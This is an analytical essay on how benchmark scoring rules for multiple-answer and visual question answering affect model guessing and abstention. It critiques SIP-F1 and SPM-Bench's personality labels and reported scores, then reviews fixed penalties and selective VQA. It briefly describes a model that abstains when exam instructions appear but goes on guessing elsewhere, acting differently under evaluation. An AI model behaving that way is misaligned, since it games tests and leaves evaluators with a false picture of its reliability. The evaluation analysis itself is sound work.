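From the two-option results, Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable for λ between 0.4 and 0.7 and γ between 4 and 8. That is true for two options, but varying λ adds no evidence, because λ multiplies the scores of the cautious and flawed answers equally and so cannot change which is higher. With three right options, the ranking changes within the same range of γ. At γ = 4 the flawed answer scores 0.36 and the cautious answer 0.30, and the cautious answer scores higher only when γ is above 6.

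Some users would prefer four right options and one wrong one to a single right option, particularly if they can check the list. The ranking on large keys is sensible for them, but it does not fit the stated aim. Partial credit meets that aim for a key of any size because it gives zero to every answer that contains an error.

The score for selecting all six options also depends on how many are right. Xiao and colleagues write that it approaches zero as wrong options accumulate, and they give it as about 0.15 in their comparison of metrics, which is the score for selecting four options when two are right. Selecting all six scores 0.04 with one right option, 0.09 with two, 0.15 with three, 0.24 with four and 0.38 with five. With four right options, it scores the same as selecting just one right option, and with five it scores almost twice as much.

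### A blank scores the same as a wrong answer

The sixfold penalty has no effect on an answer that is entirely wrong. If TP is zero, the top of the fraction is zero, and no increase in the bottom can lower the score any further. An answer of C and D to the question above scores 0. A blank also scores 0, if the scorer uses the simplified formula. (In the published version, the weighted precision of a blank is zero divided by zero, so whoever writes the scoring code has to set a value.)

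A model that cannot work out the answer therefore loses nothing by guessing, and any chance of picking a right option raises its expected score. The table gives the expected score for different numbers of random picks when two of the six options are right. The last column uses the marking scheme for questions with several right options in the JEE, India's entrance examination for engineering colleges, as *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) describes it. A complete answer earns 4 marks, an incomplete answer without errors earns 1 mark for each right option, and an answer with any wrong option scores −2. A blank is assumed to score 0.

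| Options picked at random | F1 | Partial credit | SIP-F1 | JEE marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −1.0 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −1.6 |
| Four | 0.44 | 0 | 0.09 | −2.0 |
| All six | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | −2.0 |

SIP-F1 is a clear improvement on F1. The best blind strategy changes from selecting every option to picking two at random, and its value falls from 0.50 to 0.14. But this strategy still scores better than leaving the question blank, even though on average it gives the user more wrong options than right ones. Partial credit has the same weakness, and its best blind strategy is to pick one option at random.

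Only the JEE marks can make leaving a question blank the best choice, because they give wrong answers a negative score. Suppose a candidate has one option in mind and knows that the answer key also contains others. Selecting that option earns 1 mark if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so selecting it is worthwhile only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Under SIP-F1, selecting it is worthwhile at any chance above zero.

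### Adding a doubtful option to a certain one

The paper compares strategies using answers whose outcomes are already known. An answer of A and B counts as perfect, whether the model worked out both or worked out A and guessed B. To test whether a score discourages guessing, one has to compare the options using only the information available to the model before the result is known.

Suppose a model is certain that A is right, knows that exactly two options are right, and gives B a probability *p* of being the second. If it selects only A, it scores 0.40. If it adds B and B is right, it scores 1. If it adds B and B is wrong, it has one true positive, one false positive and one omission. The modified F1 is then 2 / (2 + 6 + 1) = 0.22, and SIP-F1 is 0.13. Adding B raises the expected score if

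*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.13 > 0.40

which holds for any *p* above 31%. Under plain F1 the three scores are 0.67, 1 and 0.50, and the threshold is 33%. Under partial credit they are 0.50, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 50%.

In this case, SIP-F1 gives a model slightly more reason to guess than plain F1 does, despite counting each wrong option six times, because of the cap. Without the cap, the three scores would be 0.67, 1 and 0.22, and the threshold would be 57%. The cap lowers the guaranteed score for stopping at A from 0.67 to 0.40 but leaves the score for a perfect answer at 1, so a model gives up less by guessing B and can still earn the full point.

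The two parts of the penalty therefore have opposite effects on the threshold. If the score had the cap but counted wrong options only once, the threshold would be 14%. Counting them six times raises it to 31%. A heavier penalty on wrong options could not raise it much further. If γ were 21, enough to put the cautious answer ahead on every key of up to five options, the threshold would be 37%. Even if γ were so large that a wrong B reduced the score to zero, a model would gain from adding B at any probability above 40%, because A alone would still earn only 0.40.

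Raising λ has more effect. With γ at 6, the threshold is 14% for λ = 0.3, 31% for λ = 0.6 and 43% for λ = 0.8. It rises above plain F1's 33% when λ passes about 0.64, so the published cap is just low enough to cancel the penalty on wrong options. The paper's sensitivity analysis could not have shown this because it compared flawed answers only with each other.

SIP-F1 does stop one form of speculation here, listing both candidates. If the second right option is B or C, with a 50% chance each, the expected scores are as follows.

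| Options selected | F1 | SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Listing all three options gives the highest F1 and at least shows the user that both B and C are possible. SIP-F1 is highest when the model lists A with only one of B and C, which looks like a definite answer but has an even chance of being half wrong. Only the answer A on its own contains no guess.

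The result is similar when exactly three options are right and the model is certain of two of them. Under SIP-F1, adding a third option raises the expected score if that option has more than a 33% chance of being right, compared with 40% under F1.

The penalty works better when the model won't give a perfect answer. Suppose three options are right, and the model is certain only of A, has some confidence in B, and will not name a third. It scores 0.30 if it stops at A, 0.48 if it adds B and is right, and 0.12 if it adds B and is wrong. Adding B therefore raises the expected score only if B is more than 50% likely to be right, compared with 25% under plain F1. The cap lowers all three scores by the same proportion because none of the answers is perfect, so it doesn't affect the choice.

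### When the number of right options is unknown

A model often doesn't know how many options are right. Suppose again that it is certain of A, but this time the key is either A alone or A and B. Leaving out B is now a way to get a perfect score. If B is wrong, the model that stopped at A scores 1, and the model that added B scores 0.15. If B is right, the model that stopped at A scores 0.40, and the model that added B scores 1. Adding B gains 0.60 in one case and loses 0.85 in the other, so it is worthwhile if

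0.60*p* > 0.85(1 − *p*)

which holds above 59%. The threshold is 50% for plain F1 and 67% for partial credit.

The next table compares these thresholds with those for an answer key known to contain exactly two options. It also includes exact match, SIP-F1 without its cap, and the F-beta that ranks imperfect answers in the same order.

| Scoring rule | Exactly two options are right | The key is A, or A and B |
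|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 50% |
| SIP-F1 | 31% | 59% |
| F1 | 33% | 50% |
| Partial credit | 50% | 67% |
| SIP-F1 without the cap | 57% | 69% |
| F-beta with β² = 1/6 | 75% | 79% |

SIP-F1 and this F-beta rank every pair of imperfect answers in the same order, but the threshold for the known key is 31% under SIP-F1 and 75% under F-beta. F-beta gives the cautious answer 0.88, so a model that stops at A has little to gain from adding B. SIP-F1 makes the guess attractive because its score jumps from 0.40 to 1, a gap Xiao and colleagues introduced to separate perfect from imperfect work.

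SIP-F1 is stricter than plain F1 if the key may contain only A, and laxer if it certainly contains a second option. Most cases lie between the two. Suppose that, by a model's estimate, there is probably one more right option, which may be B or something else. SIP-F1 then sets a higher confidence threshold for guessing B than F1 does if the estimated probability of a second right option is below about 92%, and a lower one if it is above. SIP-F1 therefore encourages more guessing than F1 only on questions where the model is certain, or very nearly certain, of the size of the key.

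Whether a model is given the number of correct options depends on the wording of the question. Medical and dental schools use two formats. In what Kanzow and colleagues call Pick-N, students are told how many options are right. In Multiple-True-False, they judge each statement separately without knowing how many are true. At the university the researchers studied, the Pick-N software prevented students from marking more options than the stated number and displayed a warning if they marked fewer. The limit stops students from selecting every option, so the score needs no penalty for doing that. But the warning pushes a student who knows only that A is right to guess the rest.

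The four sample questions from SPM-Bench ask which statements are consistent with the evidence, or which one describes it correctly, without saying how many options are right. The 59% threshold therefore describes the incentive on such questions better than 31% does, unless the model can infer the number in some other way. Xu and colleagues, however, told their models in the prompt that every question had at least two right options, which rules out A alone as the complete answer. If a model also assigns a low probability to a third right option, its threshold for adding B under SIP-F1 would be close to 31%.

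In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues told three models how many options were right. The average share of exact matches rose from 33.0% to 54.0%, and the models selected an average of 0.08 too few options per question, down from 0.25. Precision hardly changed, falling from 84.6% to 83.3%, so the models were not simply filling the remaining places with poor guesses. Knowing the number of right options can itself help a model reject a wrong option as well as add a right one. But under SIP-F1, stating that number in the question would also lower the confidence a model needs for a guess at the last option to raise its expected score.

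## What SPM-Bench found with SIP-F1

Xiao and colleagues used SIP-F1 to score VLMs on SPM-Bench and to sort the models into "personalities" by how readily they speculate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.936. Some scores are higher than the published formula allows, and the measure used to assign the personalities does not distinguish models that add wrong options from models that leave out right ones.

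### The questions

SPM-Bench has 2,703 questions about microscope images. SPM stands for scanning probe microscopy, in which a fine tip measures forces or currents at a surface. IEEE's *Scanning probe microscopy* explains that probe microscopes do not form images with light or electrons. Only 1,190 of the questions use images from probe microscopes, and the other 1,513 use images from electron microscopes.

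The images come from about 825 scientific papers published between 2023 and 2025. A Gemini model wrote the questions, and four other models audited 200 of them, about 7% of the total. Mistakes in the answer key can distort SIP-F1 scores badly. If a key lists only A and B when C is also right, a model that selects all three scores 0.24 instead of 1, while a model that misses C gets full marks. Auditing with models can catch some of these mistakes, but models trained on similar material may make the same ones.

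One of the sample questions shows six electron microscope images of solid particles in a liquid. At first most of the particles have curved shapes. Particles with flat faces then appear among them, and by the last image only the flat-faced ones remain. The question asks which statements about this change are consistent with the images. In plain terms, the options are:

| Option | Statement | In the key? |
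|---|---|---|
| A | The curved particles dissolve, and the flat-faced ones grow from the dissolved material | Yes |
| B | The grainy surface of the curved particles shows that they consist of tiny crystals | Yes |
| C | The curved particles turn into flat-faced ones while staying solid | No |
| D | The speed of the change depends on how fast one kind dissolves and the other forms | Yes |
| E | There is only one kind of solid, and its particles are just changing size and shape | No |
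| F | The curved particles are glassy, with no crystal structure, and crystallise directly | No |

The images show the shapes and the order in which they appear. To choose between dissolving and changing while solid, a model also needs to know how crystals usually form in liquids. Option B goes further beyond what the images show, because glassy grains can look much like crystalline ones in this kind of image. A cautious model might therefore select only A and D, which would score 0.48. Selecting A, B, D and F would score 0.30. SIP-F1 treats leaving out B as an omission, although a microscopist might reasonably want more evidence before accepting it.

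SPM-Bench also uses images selected for published papers, so it may contain few that are too unclear to support any answer. Those are the images on which a model most needs to abstain. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* pointed out that everyday experiments produce failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations when it introduced a benchmark of routine laboratory work in November 2026.

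### The scores

Claude Opus 4.7 matched the answer key exactly on 79.3% of the questions. Its SIP-F1 was 0.936, compared with 0.710 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.594 for GPT-5.5. These models are no longer the newest, as OpenAI's November benchmark compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.5's score is surprisingly low. In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, the older GPT-5.2 scored between 0.69 and 0.76 in six subject areas, including magnetic materials and surface chemistry. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the questions, or it may have left out more options. Different settings or a different way of extracting answers could also have lowered its score.

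The average alone doesn't show how much a model speculates. A model would average 0.594 if it matched the key on 59.4% of the questions and got the rest completely wrong. A model that never selected a wrong option would get the same average if it matched the key on about 32% of the questions and gave only one of the two right options on the rest.

SIP-F1 caps the score of each imperfect answer at 0.6, but a model's average can be higher because it also includes perfect answers. Xiao and colleagues write that the metric splits models into two groups, with expert models near 1 and any model that speculates or has only partial knowledge below 0.6. However, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models they describe as speculating, averages 0.710.

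### The personality labels

Xiao and colleagues use the labels Conservative, Aggressive and Gambling for models as well as for single answers. They add a fourth label, Wise, for a model that selects most of the right options and few wrong ones, and is aware of the limits of its knowledge.

To tell these apart, Xiao and colleagues look at the gap between a model's average partial credit and its average SIP-F1. Partial credit is zero for any answer that contains a wrong option. They take a wide gap as a sign that a model selects too many options and a narrow gap as a sign of wisdom. In the February version, they cite the wide gaps of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Qwen3-VL-Plus as evidence of an aggressive or gambling personality.

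The formulas do not support this interpretation. The table shows how much each kind of answer adds to the gap when partial credit is listed first.

| Answer | Partial credit | SIP-F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the key exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One of two right options | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| One of three right options | 0.33 | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| Two of three right options | 0.67 | 0.48 | +0.19 |
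| Both right options and one wrong | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Both right options and two wrong | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Only wrong options | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit is higher than SIP-F1 when a model leaves something out, and lower when it mixes right and wrong options. This also holds for keys of other sizes. An answer with no errors that contains a share *r* of the right options gets partial credit of *r* and a SIP-F1 of 1.2*r* / (1 + *r*). Partial credit is then higher whenever *r* is above 0.2, which is true of every such answer to a key with two, three or four right options. With five, a single right option scores 0.20 on both. An answer that contains an error gets no partial credit, so its SIP-F1 is never lower.

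In the February version, Xiao and colleagues report that every model scored higher on partial credit than on SIP-F1. Partial credit can exceed SIP-F1 by a wide margin only when a model omits correct options. The two models they called aggressive or gambling therefore probably stood out for omitting correct options, since adding wrong ones would have narrowed the gap. This would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that models rarely select too many options.

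Later results give the gap as an absolute value, so readers can no longer tell which fault is more common. A gap of 0.032 appears under three of the four labels, so the labels cannot be based on the gap alone. Gemini 3 Flash is labelled Aggressive, but its partial credit is higher than its SIP-F1, as it would be for a model that mainly leaves options out.

Restoring the sign would help only partly, because the effects of leaving out right options and adding wrong ones cancel out. On questions with two right options, twelve answers that leave out one of them add 1.2 to the total difference, and five answers that contain both and one wrong option subtract 1.2. A model that gave these 17 answers would have a gap of zero despite making a mistake in every one, as would a model that selected only wrong options on every question.

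A model can leave questions blank or select wrong options and still have only a small gap between partial credit and SIP-F1. In the February version, Qwen3.5-Plus matched the key on 83.2% of the questions and had a SIP-F1 of 0.881, with partial credit 0.016 higher. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this gap that it selected virtually no wrong options. But it failed to match the key on 16.8% of the questions. If no key has more than three right options, the two averages imply that incomplete answers with no wrong options can account for at most about 12% of all questions. On at least 5% or so, well over 100 questions, it must then have left the answer blank or selected a wrong option.

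Counting the wrong and missing options directly would be simpler. Xu and colleagues did something close to this by reporting precision together with the average number of options selected. A model that speculates by adding options would have low precision and too many selections, and neither figure would cancel out the other.

### Confidence as a second sign of personality

Xiao and colleagues also recorded each model's stated confidence and its rating of question difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged about 0.90, far above its SIP-F1 of 0.710, and they present this as further evidence of an aggressive personality.

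The gap suggests overconfidence. An exact match scores 1 on SIP-F1 and other answers score zero or more, so the share of exact matches can't be higher than the average SIP-F1. If the model's confidence refers to the chance that its whole answer is right, the model overestimated that chance by at least 19 percentage points. But a model can be overconfident without selecting too many options. For example, if the key is A and B and a model selects only A with 90% confidence, it is overconfident even though it selected no wrong options.

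Qwen3.5-Plus was also overconfident by this measure, though less so than Gemini 3 Flash. Its average reported confidence was 0.935, and its answers matched the key on 83.2% of the questions, a difference of about 10 points. Xiao and colleagues call the model Wise and its confidence "fully calibrated", but these figures do not show full calibration.

SPM-Bench also interprets similar behaviour differently depending on the model's score. It treats the GPT-5 models' lower confidence on harder questions as a sign of wisdom, yet attributes Qwen3.5-Plus's high confidence to mastery of the subject, although that model rated the questions as difficult, at 0.773. It describes Gemini 3 Flash's roughly 4,077 tokens (word fragments) per answer as verbosity leading to speculation, and Qwen3.5-Plus's 4,890 as rigorous reasoning. These descriptions may be accurate, but neither the token counts nor the average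 confidence can show that, so in these cases the label adds little to the SIP-F1 score.

### Scores above the maximum

SIP-F1 caps imperfect answers at 0.6, so a model's average score can't exceed EM + 0.6(1 − EM), where EM is its share of exact matches. Two of the reported scores are above this limit.

| Model | Exact match | Highest possible SIP-F1 | Reported SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.793 | 0.917 | 0.936 |
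| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0.735 | 0.894 | 0.908 |

The true maximum is lower still, because no imperfect answer reaches 0.6. If keys contain at most three right options, the best imperfect answer selects two of the three and scores 0.48. Opus 4.7 could then have averaged no more than 0.892 and Sonnet 4.6 no more than about 0.862. The reported scores exceed these limits by more than 0.04, which is too much for rounding to explain.

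To reach their reported scores, Opus 4.7 would have needed to average 0.69 on the questions it did not match exactly, and Sonnet 4.6 would have needed to average 0.65. Without the cap, leaving out one of two right options would score 0.67, and leaving out one of three would score 0.80. The figures could therefore have come from a calculation that omitted the cap. The exact-match scores could also be wrong, or the two columns could come from different runs. The scoring code and the models' individual answers would show which explanation is right.

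The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Xiao and colleagues say the main table covers 18 models, but it lists 17. The February version gives the range of exact-match scores as 0.43 to 0.68 but later reports 0.832 for Qwen3.5-Plus. They may simply have added that model after writing the first passage.

These problems affect the top of the ranking. Qwen3.5-Plus had a higher exact-match score in February than Opus 4.7 had later, but a lower SIP-F1. If the questions and answer key stayed the same, Opus 4.7 ranks higher on SIP-F1 only because of how the scorer treated imperfect answers, which is the part of the calculation in doubt. Until the discrepancy is resolved, exact match is a safer basis for comparing these models, even though it ignores partial knowledge. The gap between Opus 4.7 (0.936) and GPT-5.5 (0.594) is much too large for an error of this size to reverse.

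### SIP-F1 and calibration error

Xiao and colleagues also report expected calibration error (ECE) for six models. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, so a lower ECE means better calibration. The paper describes SIP-F1 and ECE as "orthogonal", meaning that the two measure independent qualities.

SIP-F1 depends only on the options selected. Two models that gave identical answers would have the same SIP-F1 even if one reported 50% confidence throughout and the other 90%, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) could be very different.

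Models with a higher SIP-F1 tended to have a lower calibration error (ECE). Across the six models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

Six models are too few to establish a general relationship. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.97 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with a very strong inverse relationship and also with none. The interval also assumes that the six models are a random sample, which they are not. The results do not support the claim of independence either.

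A strong inverse correlation between accuracy and calibration error (ECE) would also be weak evidence that high-scoring models report lower confidence when they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose three models report 90% confidence on every question and are right on 50%, 60% and 70% of them. Their calibration errors are 40, 30 and 20 points, so the correlation is exactly −1, even though each model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Something similar may have happened on SPM-Bench, where Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus reported nearly the same average confidence despite a large difference in their scores. Testing this would require checking whether each model was less confident on the questions it got wrong.

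## Fixed penalties for wrong answers

Under F1 and SIP-F1, no answer can score below zero, so a model that has no basis for an answer can guess at little or no risk. The simplest alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. A model that guesses too often can then score less than one that never answers.

### From penalty to threshold

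If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *c*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

| Penalty *c* | Answering threshold | Expected score from answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −1.2 |
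| 100 | 99.0% | −19.2 |

The threshold depends only on *c*. Unlike the F1 threshold, it doesn't fall as the model gets worse, and a developer can set it as high as they like.

The rule also works for questions with several right options if the scorer gives 1 point for each right option selected and deducts *c* for each wrong one. Suppose two of six options, A and B, are right, and *c* is 1. Selecting A and B scores 2, adding C reduces that to 1, and selecting all six scores −2. Selecting only C and D also scores −2, which is worse than leaving the question blank. The threshold for selecting each option is 50%, whatever else the model has selected.

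The next table applies a penalty of 1 to the SimpleVQA and WorldVQA results given earlier. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct | Incorrect | F-score | Score at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-vision-pro-128k | SimpleVQA | 39.7 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SimpleVQA | 43.2 | 51.7 | 44.3 | −8.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | WorldVQA | 24.5 | 59.2 | 26.7 | −34.7 |
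| GPT-5.2 | WorldVQA | 28.0 | 66.6 | 28.7 | −38.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | WorldVQA | 47.4 | 52.0 | 47.5 | −4.6 |

Under this penalty, the two SimpleVQA models no longer tie, and GPT-5.1 moves ahead of GPT-5.2. Four of the five models would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. However, neither benchmark used it, so abstaining would not have raised the models' scores.

### Correction for guessing in school tests

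Examiners have long used a small penalty to cancel the benefit of blind guessing. On a question with *k* options, a wrong answer costs 1/(*k* − 1) points. A blind guess is right with probability 1/*k*, so its expected score is

1/*k* − ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × 1/(*k* − 1) = 0

With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 25%. The penalty cancels the 250 points per thousand questions that random guessing would otherwise earn on average, but it doesn't discourage better-informed guesses. A student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing.

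Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived suitable strategies for six scoring procedures. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, pointed out that the instructions usually given with these formulas discourage guessing, even though answering never lowers a student's expected mark.

Students who dislike risk or misjudge their own certainty may still leave questions blank, so their marks reflect their attitude to risk as well as their knowledge. The forum post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student who objected on principle to guessing when wrong answers lost marks, but guessed on a later test with no penalty. The writer calculated that guessing on thirty questions under the first test's rule had only about a 2% chance of losing marks overall. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, because that rule encourages everyone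 to answer and makes marks less sensitive to differences in students' confidence and attitude to risk.

Their point that answering never hurts holds only for penalties this small. At *c* = 3, a blind guess among four options loses 2 points on average. Their concern about attitudes to risk also applies to models, since two models with the same knowledge can score differently if one guesses more readily. That difference distorts the results of an exam meant to measure knowledge, but it is part of what a test of an assistant for blind people should measure, because the user bears the consequences of the guesses.

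### Effective Reliability

Whitehead and colleagues introduced a fixed penalty to VQA in 2022 with a score called Effective Reliability. They used VQA v2, a standard dataset in which ten people answered each question. Because people often answer differently, the usual accuracy measure gives partial credit. An answer earns 0.3 if one of the ten people gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. Effective Reliability keeps these credits, gives 0 for abstaining, and deducts the penalty *c* for an answer that none of the ten gave.

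Partial credit raises the threshold slightly. Let *q* be the probability that the answer earns any credit, and *a* the average credit when it does. Answering is then worthwhile if

*q* > *c* / (*a* + *c*)

For example, with *c* = 1 and an average credit of 0.6, the threshold is 62.5% instead of 50%. But the penalty doesn't apply to an answer that any of the ten people gave, so an answer that only one of them gave earns 0.3 at any *c*.

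Whitehead and colleagues first used the probability a model gave its answer to decide when it should abstain. They then trained a selector, a small separate network that uses the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer to predict how much credit the answer will earn. For each value of *c*, they chose the cut-off that scored best on one set of questions and tested it on about 106,000 others. The table shows the results for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of their four models, with scores multiplied by 100.

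| Penalty *c* | Always answering | Using its own probability | Using the selector | Share answered with the selector | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 79% | 18.2% |
| 10 | −153 | 21.9 | 25.9 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 100 | −2,163 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.6% |

The highest possible score at every penalty is 70.0, the model's ordinary accuracy. The model would reach it by abstaining only when its answer would earn no credit. When it always answered, about 22% of its answers matched nobody's, and at *c* = 100 each of those cancelled the credit from a hundred correct ones. The selector makes little difference at *c* = 1 but almost triples the score at *c* = 100, where the model has to identify the few answers that are nearly certain.

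At *c* = 100, a few errors can greatly lower the score. Judging from the published figures, only about 35 answers in the whole test matched no annotator's answer when the selector was used, but they lowered the score from about 11.3 to 8.0. Mistakes in the answer key could therefore affect the score a great deal. Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand every answer marked wrong at this penalty and found that the vast majority were wrong. Correcting the marks for the rest changed the scores slightly but not the rankings. Such a high penalty would not work on a small test, because a single wrong answer in 500 questions would lower the score by 20 points.

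*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which studies VLMs' mistakes in reading text in images, changes how the score treats partly correct answers. It scores each answer as 2*y* − 1, where *y* is the answer's degree of correctness from 0 to 1. A half-correct answer then scores the same as abstaining, and an answer with a correctness of 0.3 loses 0.4 points, whereas it would gain 0.3 under Whitehead and colleagues' version.

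### How newer models score

Newer models have done much better on VQA v2, although their scores under the heaviest penalty are still far below their ordinary accuracy. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) used the same test questions as the 2022 study. The researchers trained several copies of a model, each without a different portion of the training data, and recorded how well each copy answered the questions it had not seen. The selector learned from these results which questions to avoid. With this selector, the OFA-Large model scored 68.0, 42.8 and 18.8 at penalties of 1, 10 and 100, compared with an accuracy of 77.8%.

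Higher accuracy did not always bring a higher penalised score. When Dancette and colleagues gave OFA-Large more training data, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 77.8%. But when it used its own probability to decide whether to abstain, its score at *c* = 100 fell from 8.2 to 6.3.

The Reliable VQA Challenge of 2025 also used a penalty of 100. *Improving VQA Reliability* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which scored 39.6 with an accuracy of 84.1%. The organisers' baseline scored 23.0 with an accuracy of 81.4%. Another team was more accurate, at 83.0%, but scored slightly lower, at 22.7. Most of the winner's advantage came from better decisions about when to abstain. It used Qwen2-VL-7B to answer, and combined confidence estimates from two selectors and two other VLMs that had learned to check its answers. With one selector alone it scored 30.9. The challenge used different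 questions from the earlier studies, so its scores are only roughly comparable with theirs.

All these systems had a cut-off chosen to suit the penalty. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests open VLMs without such a cut-off, on 512 questions from VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photographs and questions, and on 2,424 photographs of dishes that the models had to name. It also develops two methods that combine an instruction to abstain with text generation that gives more weight to the image. The table shows scores at *c* = 1 for ordinary answering and for one of these methods, IP-M3ID.

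| Model | Dishes, ordinary | Dishes, IP-M3ID | VizWiz, ordinary | VizWiz, IP-M3ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −39.2 | 7.6 | −31.4 | −24.2 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | −31.9 | −1.2 | −45.7 | −9.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | −13.8 | −1.3 | −28.6 | 2.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −65.8 | −42.8 | −38.1 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.9 | 16.1 | −6.6 | 5.0 |

With ordinary answering, all five models scored worse on VizWiz, the set of blind users' questions, than a system that never answered. One reason is that 166 of the 512 questions had no answer in the photograph, and the models declined only 11% to 25% of those. IP-M3ID improved every score, but only two VizWiz scores were positive at *c* = 1. At *c* = 10, the published figures imply that all the VizWiz scores in the table would be below −180. A stricter cut-off would avoid such scores, though some models might then answer almost nothing.

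### Why grading may sustain hallucination

Kalai and colleagues argue that the shortage of penalties for wrong answers helps to explain why language models still hallucinate. They first show that a model pretrained to predict text will produce some false statements even if all its training text is true.

Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. This classifier can be tested on an equal mix of valid statements and errors. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on that test. Classification must fail on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless the training text repeats them. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once,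 the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but the second part of the argument is that benchmarks discourage this. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, and most benchmarks count an abstention as an error. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, nine of which marked answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations. The researchers argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

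To illustrate the problem, they applied a simple safeguard to four leading models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If not, its final reply was "I don't know". The table gives average scores per question, without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with | Score at *c* = 1, without | Score at *c* = 1, with |
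|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy but raised the penalised score for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment shows that this incentive exists, but it cannot show how often developers have rejected a safeguard for this reason, or how much hallucination would remain if benchmarks changed.

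### Stating the penalty in the question

A penalty that the scorer applies afterwards gives the model no way of knowing how cautious to be. In its 2025 paper, OpenAI proposed adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and explains that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty comes from solving the threshold formula for *c*:

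*c* / (1 + *c*) = *t*, so *c* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75% gives 3, and a target of 90% gives 9. (The paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Exams that deduct marks, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, likewise explain the rule to candidates.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric" and offer a second way to word the rule. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0, so both versions give the same incentives. They consider this version easier to understand, because a model that gets 75% credit for abstaining should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

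Stating the rule can also separate what a model knows from how readily it guesses. Without a stated rule, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of them. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The older model's lead had come from guessing. (Whether models lower their guessing enough when the stated penalty is high is a separate matter.)

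Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt includes the exam instructions and go on guessing elsewhere. A benchmark with an unstated penalty is closer to ordinary use, but developers may disagree about how cautious a model should have been.

### Who should choose the penalty

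Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does. Whitehead and colleagues leave the choice of penalty to whoever deploys the system. OpenAI's 2025 paper says that matching the penalty to the harm is impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. It argues that stating the penalty makes grading fair even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, since every model can adapt to it.

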